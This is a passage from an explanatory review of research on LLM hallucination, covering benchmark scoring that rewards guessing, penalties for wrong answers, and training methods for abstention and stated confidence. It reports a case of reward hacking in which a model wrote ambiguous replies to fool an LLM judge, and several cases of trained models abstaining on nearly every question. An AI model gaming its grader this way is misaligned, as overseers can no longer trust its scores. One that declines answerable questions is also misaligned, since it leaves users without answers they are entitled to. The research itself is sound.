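The pretraining bound does not mean that a finished chatbot must hallucinate, because post-training can change how the model uses its probabilities. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a tradeoff in which post-training reduced hallucination but made calibration worse. However, their theorem concerns calibration on the facts a model generates, which is not quite the same as calibration on multiple-choice questions.

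Kalai and colleagues explain why finished models still guess by comparing them to students in an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random guess at Kalai's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

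The proof assumes only that some plausible answer has a chance of being correct, so it applies to any kind of model, including one that searches the web. When a search doesn't settle a question, guessing still scores better than abstaining.

### Deriving a penalty for wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points and an abstention still scores 0. A model with a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

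*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), which is the confidence threshold *t*. Solving *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) for the penalty gives

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The table applies this to a model that is 40% sure of its answer.

| Confidence threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Answer |
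| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | Abstain |

The September 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*, the model should again answer only when it is more than *t* sure. If *t* is 0.75, the model that is 40% sure would average 0.4 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining.

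Statisticians have studied penalties like these since at least 1970, and exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric in the 2026 journal version. The right penalty depends on the situation, since a made-up acronym usually does less harm than a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry. Developers would struggle to agree on one penalty for every question, but a model can adjust to whatever penalty the question states. The same model could then do best at every threshold *t* by answering whenever it is more than *t* sure and abstaining otherwise, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

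### How the main benchmarks treat "I don't know"

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and a leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards and found that nine of them grade answers, or parts of answers, as simply right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The nine include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from dozens of fields.

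The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. But the grading instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, which may include hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore still score below a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration by asking models how confident they are in each answer. Kalai and colleagues do not think this is a good measure of hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would get a perfect calibration score.

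Kalai and colleagues examined a small sample of ten benchmarks, which they chose for their influence. The organisation behind HELM, one of the four leaderboards, maintains hundreds of other tests, and some do reward abstention. In one test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim both run from a bombing, and the model is asked who planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Kalai and colleagues reply that tests like this get much less attention than the headline rankings. Adding a single test might stop a model from opening its replies with "Certainly", because no other test rewards that habit, but it is less likely to stop guessing, which many tests reward.

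The ten benchmarks show little sign of having changed. The journal version, published in April 2026, reports no new scoring rule for any of them, but it relies on four leaderboards consulted in June 2025. One of these, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating that year. Outside the leaderboards, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%. But developers still often use plain accuracy as the headline result on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, though its creators did not intend this.

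### What happens when the scoring changes

SimpleQA shows how much the choice of score can matter. Kalai and colleagues gave the questions to two OpenAI models, first without mentioning any scoring rule:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it made more than three times as many errors. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, as in the last column, puts GPT-5-mini far ahead. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini stopped declining questions and overtook o4-mini on accuracy as well, by 21.8% to 20.2%. Its earlier accuracy was lower partly because it had declined questions that it could sometimes guess correctly.

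In a larger experiment in February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring would discourage a developer from adopting a simple fix for hallucination. A model answered each question twice and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows average scores without and with the fix.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told to make its best guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
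|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the prompt didn't state the scoring rule, the fix cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix. When the prompt stated the rule, the fix improved every model's score.

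The improvement in the middle column is less impressive than it looks, because Kalai and colleagues changed the fix for that condition. When the model's two answers disagreed, it chose the better one instead of abstaining. The right-hand column is a fairer test of the original fix. It also shows that these models were far from behaviourally calibrated, since they still guessed too much when told the penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the fix, so each would have done better by declining every question.

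These results support the claim that accuracy scoring can make a useful fix look bad, but they don't show how much today's models hallucinate because of benchmark scoring. To measure that, researchers would have to train copies of the same model under different scoring rules. Later work on abstention rewards comes closer to doing this. Developers also don't always base releases on accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it had lower accuracy on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

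### What the argument leaves out

Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is too simple. Their scheme gives the same score to a date that is wrong by one day and one that is wrong by a century. A model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a shaky detail or asking the user a question, and the three categories don't clearly cover these responses.

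Long answers are even harder to score. Under the theory, a biography can count as one error if it contains any falsehood, but a biography with one wrong date is better than one with twenty. Kalai and colleagues agree that degrees of hallucination would make more sense here, though their penalty does not account for them. Their definition of error also leaves out context that is not in the prompt or response, as in the question about phones.

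One practical objection to open rubrics, raised in the journal version, is that users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model could therefore do well on tests that state a threshold and still misjudge how sure it should be in an ordinary conversation. Tests with unstated penalties could measure whether a model recognises when a mistake would be serious, but someone would first have to decide how serious each mistake is. Kalai and colleagues defend open rubrics as more objective because everyone can see the rule, even if the threshold is arbitrary.

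### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim in "Hallucination is Inevitable" (Xu et al., 2024) that language models cannot avoid hallucinating. Their counterexample is a system that would never hallucinate because it combines a calculator with a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

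The disagreement depends largely on what counts as a hallucination. Xu and co-authors work in a formal world of computable functions, where each input has one correct output. If every other output counts as a hallucination, then "I don't know" does too, and abstaining cannot help. Kalai and colleagues count abstention as valid, so for them a model hallucinates only if it gives a wrong answer.

The bound on hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to models that stay calibrated, so Kalai and Vempala warn against reading it as proof that hallucination is inevitable, despite the paper's title. OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues similarly separates hallucination from accuracy. No model will ever be 100% accurate, since some questions have no available answer, but a model can avoid hallucinating on those questions by declining to answer them.

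The calculator and database avoid errors by answering almost nothing, so they are a poor guide to what a useful chatbot can achieve. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, on models that generalise beyond their training data. This work shows that, for broad classes of languages, such a model must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

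A model also has to identify which of its answers are doubtful. GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, yet more than half of its answers were wrong.

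## Training a model to abstain and to state its confidence

Researchers have tried to train models to say "I don't know" when they are likely to be wrong and to answer otherwise. They have also trained models to state how likely an answer is to be right, so that a user or program can decide whether to accept it. Their experiments use small open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and questions with known answers.

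### Relabelling what the model does not know

In R-Tuning, a 2023 method described in *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the developer samples several of the model's answers to each training question. Where the model seems uncertain, the developer replaces the reference answer with "I don't know". The developer then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, to imitate the new answers.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule: they sampled 256 answers to each question and relabelled it "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the correct answer to every question, whether or not it knows that answer. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised the wrong answers of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B from 44.5% to 71.1%. They suggest that training a model to imitate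 answers it does not know encourages it to make things up. Relabelling reduced wrong answers to 39.5%, but it also reduced correct answers from 40.1% to 25.8%.

Models lost more correct answers on unfamiliar tasks. After R-Tuning on CRAG, a model declined 91.3% of the school maths problems in GSM8K and solved only 2.4%, down from 83.0%. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama with their own version of R-Tuning on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it declined 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions in ARC-Challenge, and its correct answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. Gao and colleagues think that such models memorise patterns of refusal instead of learning to judge each question.

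The labels also go out of date during training. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in all 256 attempts, so the question is labeled "I don't know". As training improves the model's recall, it may start to get that question right, but the label still trains it to decline. Different models can answer different questions correctly, so developers have to repeat the sampling for every model.

### When answering pays

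Reinforcement learning can do without these labels, because the reward itself can make abstaining worthwhile when the model is unsure. The calculation behind Kalai and colleagues' penalties carries over to rewards, with one addition: an abstention can earn *a* instead of 0. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −*c*, a model with probability *p* of being right should answer when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > *a*

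which rearranges to

*p* > (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. When *a* is 0, the penalty for a threshold *t* is again *t*/(1 − *t*). The table shows the threshold for several settings and the better choice for a model that is 40% sure.

| Reward for abstaining, *a* | Penalty for a wrong answer, *c* | Confidence threshold | Better choice at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
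| −1 | 1 | 0% | Answer |
| −0.5 | 1 | 25% | Answer |
| −0.25 | 1 | 37.5% | Answer |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | Abstain |
| 0.3 | 1 | 65% | Abstain |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | Abstain |
| 0 | 3 | 75% | Abstain |

The formula treats *p* as known, but the model has to learn from its rewards which questions it tends to get wrong.

### Training with three rewards

Wei and colleagues set *a* to 0 and *c* to 1, and called the resulting method TruthRL. They trained with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several responses to the same question. The algorithm compares each response's reward *r* with the average for the group:

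advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Under a right-or-wrong reward, an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer. A group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers therefore gives the model no training signal, and any group with a correct answer makes abstaining less likely. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, abstention soon disappeared. Under TruthRL's reward, an abstention earns more than a wrong answer. Abstaining becomes less likely only if the group's average reward is above 0, that is, if correct answers outnumber wrong ones.

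The table shows results for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents supplied alongside each question.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three rewards, *a* = −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three rewards, *a* = 0 (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three rewards, *a* = 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

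With the documents, TruthRL more than halved the wrong answers and raised the number of correct ones. Without them, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, but correct answers also fell, from 40.1% to 38.7%. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL's model declined to answer 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong, while models trained only for accuracy got nearly all of them wrong.

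Wei and colleagues recommend *a* = 0 because it gave the best score, which they define as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. That score has a confidence threshold of 50%, the same as TruthRL's reward, so it favours the model trained with that threshold. If each abstention earned half a point in the evaluation, the model trained with *a* = 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

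Wei and colleagues also tested whether fixed labels could improve reinforcement learning. They gave the model 1 point for abstaining on questions that it had failed 256 times before training. With a right-or-wrong reward, this cut wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3% on average over four question sets. With TruthRL's reward, wrong answers stayed at about 19% and correct answers fell from 44.4% to 42.1%. The researchers attribute this second result to the labels, which stayed fixed while the questions the model could answer changed.

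### When a model abstains on everything

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the penalty at 1. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The "no training" row shows the models' results before the researchers added that option.

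| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 46.8 / 53.2 / – | 67.5 / 32.5 / – |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The pattern roughly fits the formula. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model has no reason to abstain at a threshold of 25%, and neither model abstained there. As the threshold rose, both abstained on more questions.

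When declining a question earned 0.3 points, Qwen became selective about which questions it answered, but Granite declined them all. The models' starting accuracy may explain the difference. Answering every question as it did before training would have earned Granite an average of about −0.06 points, so declining everything was a large improvement. Qwen would have averaged 0.35 by answering everything, which is more than it would have earned by declining everything. Granite could have earned still more by declining only the questions it got wrong, but it never learned to do so. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

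Gao and colleagues found the same collapse with TruthRL's reward and call it the "abstention trap". Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a hard question, and seven are wrong and one is an abstention. Each wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and the abstention gets 0, so the group average is −0.875. After division by the standard deviation, the abstention has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong answer has about −0.38, so the algorithm pushes the model strongly towards abstaining.

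A lower reward for abstaining would not weaken this push. When a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them, so *a* = −0.5 and *a* = 0.5 produce the same advantages. The exact value of *a* matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

Early in training, most of the groups that could influence abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. The model learned to abstain before it had learned to answer well. In a run with batches of 64, Llama eventually abstained every time. Every response then received a reward of 0, so none scored above the average and the model stopped learning.

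### Keeping the correct answers

KARL, Gao and colleagues' remedy, replaces fixed labels with a check of which questions the model can answer. The model generates eight responses to each question. If at least one is correct, correct answers receive a reward of 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both receive −1. If none is correct, abstentions receive 1 and wrong answers receive −1. Because the check always uses the current model, it does not become outdated as R-Tuning's labels do.

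Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward, which gives 0 to both wrong answers and abstentions. On these questions, a group containing only those two outcomes doesn't train the model to prefer either one, which gives the model time to improve its answers. The other half uses the live check so that the model keeps its ability to abstain. In the second stage, every question uses the live check.

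Gao and colleagues compared KARL with the earlier methods on Natural Questions, without retrieved documents. The table shows the share of questions each method answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 18.4 / 56.8 | 9.3 / 3.3 / 87.4 |
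| TruthRL's reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

After training with KARL, both models gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than before. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions not used in training, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5% and its correct answers rose from 55.8% to 57.7%. With TruthRL's reward, wrong answers fell further, to 4.0%, but correct answers dropped to 39.0%.

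Whether KARL is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. It ranks first for both models on Gao and colleagues' own measure of reliability. But if each wrong answer cancels a correct one, TruthRL's reward scores higher for Qwen (6.8 points to 2.1), while KARL still scores higher for Llama (26.0 to 23.4).

KARL's reward sets a lower confidence threshold than TruthRL's, which is 50%. Suppose the other seven responses are all answers, each with probability *p* of being right. An abstention then earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)⁷, while an answer earns 1 with probability *p*. Abstaining is the better choice only when (1 − *p*)⁷ is greater than *p*, which means that *p* is below about 20%. This estimate ignores the division by the standard deviation, and the threshold rises as the model abstains more often. The lower threshold helps to explain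 why KARL's reward leaves more wrong answers than TruthRL's.

The live check also depends on the number of responses. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, eight responses will all be wrong 43% of the time, and four will all be wrong 66% of the time. With four responses per question, KARL more often treated a question as unknown when the model could sometimes answer it. Llama's correct answers on Natural Questions fell to 32.2%, and it declined to answer 56.8% of the questions.

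Gao and colleagues also found a form of reward hacking. When a language model judged whether each response was correct, wrong or an abstention, the model in training began to write ambiguous responses. The judge marked these as correct if they contained the right answer and as abstentions otherwise, so the model avoided the penalty for mistakes. Gao and colleagues therefore had a program first count any response containing a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention, and they sent only the remaining responses to the judge.

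That rule also has borderline cases. For example, a model trained with TruthRL's reward was asked what would happen after farmers hunted the local hawks. It predicted more chickens but added that it did not know the exact outcome. The program counted the response as an abstention even though it contained a prediction.

### When every response earns the same reward

GRPO learns only from differences in reward among the answers a model samples for the same question, so it cannot teach a model to abstain if the model never tries it. Jha and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained Granite on open-ended maths questions, which have no "I don't know" option. Before training, the model abstained on 0.03% of the questions. Reinforcement learning raised its share of correct answers from 46% to 66%, but the trained model never abstained.

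They avoided this problem by first fine-tuning the model briefly with "I don't know" in place of the reference answer for a random 30% of the training questions, so that reinforcement learning would have some abstentions to reward. The model then answered 35% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 39%. It made about half as many mistakes as the untrained model, but gave far fewer correct answers than the model without the extra fine-tuning.

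Relabelling the questions the model had got wrong, in the style of R-Tuning, worked worse on the maths questions. After reinforcement learning, the model got 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues blame the number of relabelled questions, because the model was already declining to answer about 60% of the time after fine-tuning. They suggest limiting abstention labels to 20–30% of the data.

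Gao and colleagues had the same lack of examples when they used only the right-or-wrong reward in KARL's first stage. By the second stage, Llama no longer produced any abstentions to reward, and it finished training without declining any questions. Easy training questions had nearly the same effect. When Llama could already answer about 90% of them, it learned to decline only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. KARL worked about as well as usual with questions that Llama could answer only about 10% of the time. Developers therefore need to include enough questions that the model cannot answer.

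Terven and colleagues identify a related problem with teaching a model how heavily mistakes are penalized. A correct answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong answer earns −*t* and an abstention earns 0, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*. If every response in a group is an answer, each reward contains the same −*t*, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group average. The algorithm then makes the same adjustment whether *t* is 60% or 90%. The penalty has a direct effect only when the group contains both answers and abstentions.

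### Choosing which answers to show

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a second component to decide which of the model's answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-14B and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open.

For reinforcement learning, they trained four variants three times each and stated a confidence threshold of 60%, 75% or 90% in every prompt. The alternative was a selector, a copy of the model trained to predict whether a given answer was correct. They trained it on 8,000 of the original model's answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, then used another 500 questions to adjust its predictions to match how often the answers were right. The system showed an answer only if the selector's estimated probability that it was correct exceeded the threshold.

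They tested every method at two new thresholds, 65% and 85%. The table gives average coverage and the percentage of answers that were wrong, not counting abstentions. The score uses the rewards that Terven and colleagues defined, so a model that declines every question gets 0.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage / error / score | NQ-Open: coverage / error / score |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% / 42.9% / −0.1412 | 57.1% / 74.1% / −0.2786 |
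| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% / 22.1% / +0.0091 | 10.0% / 48.5% / −0.0225 |
| Original model's own confidence, adjusted | 20.2% / 23.0% / +0.0242 | 10.7% / 63.6% / −0.0308 |
| Selector | 30.9% / 14.5% / +0.0425 | 9.5% / 43.0% / −0.0120 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the original model's confidence allowed and made fewer mistakes on them. This advantage held in all three training runs and barely changed when Terven and colleagues corrected the grading mistakes their reviewer had found.

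The best reinforcement learning variant did much better than the prompt alone, but it hardly responded to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced its coverage by about two percentage points, while the selector's coverage fell from about 41% to 21%. Another variant, trained with a fixed penalty regardless of the threshold in the prompt, responded as much as the best one did. The differences between the four variants were also inconsistent between runs.

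These results do not show which approach is better in general. Terven and colleagues used only 504 training questions for reinforcement learning, about a quarter as many as for the selector, because each reinforcement learning run took longer. The 12 reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours, while the selector's three runs took 1.9 hours.

The selector's success did not carry over to NQ-Open. At a threshold of 85%, at most 15% of its answers should have been wrong, but 33.8% were. Declining every question would have scored better. Terven and colleagues had adjusted the selector's estimates only on TriviaQA. They cite earlier work by Kamath and colleagues in which a similar component improved when given some examples from outside its usual subject. A developer could try this, but would need correct answers for the new kind of question.

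### Rewarding truthful confidence

A model that states its confidence doesn't need a single threshold for answering, since each user can decide how much confidence to require. But the training reward has to be highest when the model reports its confidence honestly, or the model will learn to state whatever confidence gets the most reward.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, has this property. Let *q* be the stated confidence, and let *z* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is

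(*q* − *z*)²

and lower is better. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on *q*, so the average is lowest when *q* equals *p*. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

The gap has to be squared. If the penalty were the distance between *q* and *z*, the same model would get an average penalty of 0.42 by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

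Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with a reward for accuracy. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about the question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence. Its reward is

*z* − (*q* − *z*)²

A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

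Under the Brier score alone, a wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores perfectly, which is the same loophole as in the calibration measure in Humanity's Last Exam. RLCR's reward closes this loophole by including an accuracy term. Such an answer then earns 0, while an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average if the model states its confidence as *p*. The model therefore does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely to be correct and stating its confidence truthfully.

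Some scoring rules that reward truthful confidence would not work in RLCR. The logarithmic score is one, because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 10% chance of being right would average about −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. The deliberate error would score higher whenever the honest answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that scoring rules with a bounded penalty can avoid this problem.

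### Confidence on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

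They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average is the expected calibration error, and 0 means perfect calibration.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 |
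| Right-or-wrong reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 |

Users could learn nothing from the confidence of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. Its accuracy was 63.0% and its calibration error was 0.37, which is what we would expect if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

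The model's confidence was much less reliable on the other sets. Its calibration error was 0.21, less than half the error with the right-or-wrong reward, but stated confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points on average. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%. Damani and colleagues say that the error on unfamiliar tasks often remains high.

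They suggest that RLCR transfers as well as it does partly because the model's accuracy changes during training, so it has to keep revising its confidence. Reasoning about uncertainty also helps, but less than the reward does. When they asked the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 without the analysis.

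In a separate experiment, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of careful reasoning about uncertainty before training it on maths problems. On unfamiliar tasks, the fine-tuning reduced the calibration error from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) arrived at the same reward as RLCR in a different way. The researchers, most of them at ByteDance, first trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with a random confidence threshold in each prompt and a matching penalty for mistakes. The threshold had little effect on the model's behaviour, and the model declined too many problems even when the threshold was 0.

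They then had the model state a confidence *q*, and let a program abstain on its behalf whenever *q* was below the threshold *t*. They rescaled the rewards to 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for an abstention, which keeps the threshold at *t*. The model answers at every threshold up to *q* and abstains at every threshold above it. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, its average reward is

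*q*(2*z* − 1) + (*q* − *q*²) = 2*qz* − *q*² = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

The last step works because *z* is 0 or 1, so *z*² equals *z*. One training run can therefore prepare a model for every threshold, without putting a different threshold in each prompt.

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, this training produced a calibration error of 0.032, compared with 0.223 after training with a right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy was also slightly higher, at 75.5% compared with 70.5%. The calibration figures use a smoothed version of the error, so they are not directly comparable with Damani and colleagues' results.

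Wu and colleagues then tested the model, which had trained only on maths, on SimpleQA's factual questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, while its accuracy stayed at about 6%. When one of its correct answers was compared with one of its wrong ones, the correct answer had the higher confidence about 70% of the time, up from 56%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can learn calibration separately from factual knowledge.

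The result supports a weaker version of that claim. The model learned to state lower confidence in a subject it had not been trained on, but a calibration error of 0.459 with 6% accuracy suggests that its stated confidence still averaged about 50%. Wu and colleagues also tested a rule under which the model abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%. It would have made the right choice, either answering correctly or declining a question it would have got wrong, on 54% of the questions, compared with about 94% if it had declined them all. They describe the calibration error as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451, but Gemini answered more than half the questions correctly.

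Some reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn. Wu and colleagues also used this prediction as a confidence estimate, but it transferred less well. The critic's calibration error was much lower than that of stated confidence on a set of very hard maths problems (0.061 versus 0.177), but much higher on SimpleQA (0.665 versus 0.459).

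Wu and colleagues also had the model state a confidence for each step of a maths solution, although the training data only showed whether the final answer was right. They first multiplied the step confidences to get an overall confidence, but a model can then give each of ten steps 80% and report only 11% overall, without showing which step was wrong. They then used the lowest step confidence instead, so the model had to give at least one step low confidence to report low confidence in the solution. Given a correct step and a wrong one, the model assigned more confidence to the correct step 79% of the time with this rule, compared with 74% with multiplication and 62% before training.

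## Rewarding factual accuracy in long answers

A short answer is right, wrong or an abstention, so a single reward can score it. A biography may contain twenty true claims and ten false ones, and declining to write it would lose the true ones. Training still needs one reward for the whole answer, or at least a ranking of answers. Researchers usually start from factual precision, the share of claims that a verifier accepts, but a model can raise its precision in ways that make its answers worse.

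### Learning from ranked pairs

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, ranked answers by precision. They had a small Llama model write ten biographies of each of 296 people and scored every biography with FActScore. In each of the 45 possible pairs per person, the biography with the higher score became the preferred answer, so nobody had to label the pairs by hand.

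They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer *y*, and π₀(*y*) the probability that the starting model gave it. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, DPO minimizes

−ln σ(β[ln(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − ln(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*))])

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

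A Llama-2-7B model trained only to imitate sampled biographies made 12.2 correct claims and 5.2 wrong ones per biography. Rewarding factual accuracy raised the correct claims to 17.1 and cut the wrong ones to 2.0. Meta's own chat version of the model made 19.0 correct claims but 6.4 wrong ones.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results, so they also hired people to check answers from the older Llama-1 against Wikipedia. These checkers found that biographies improved from 58% correct to 85%, about the same gain as FActScore showed. For answers to medical questions, they found a gain of 18 percentage points, compared with 27 under FActScore, so the automatic score overstated the improvement by about half. The style also changed, with GPT-4 rating the new answers as less conversational for 31 of 40 questions.

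Tian and colleagues also tried ranking answers without any reference text. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and measured confidence by the share of responses that gave the most common answer. This cut errors in Llama-2's biographies almost as far, to 2.1, but correct claims fell slightly, to 11.3.

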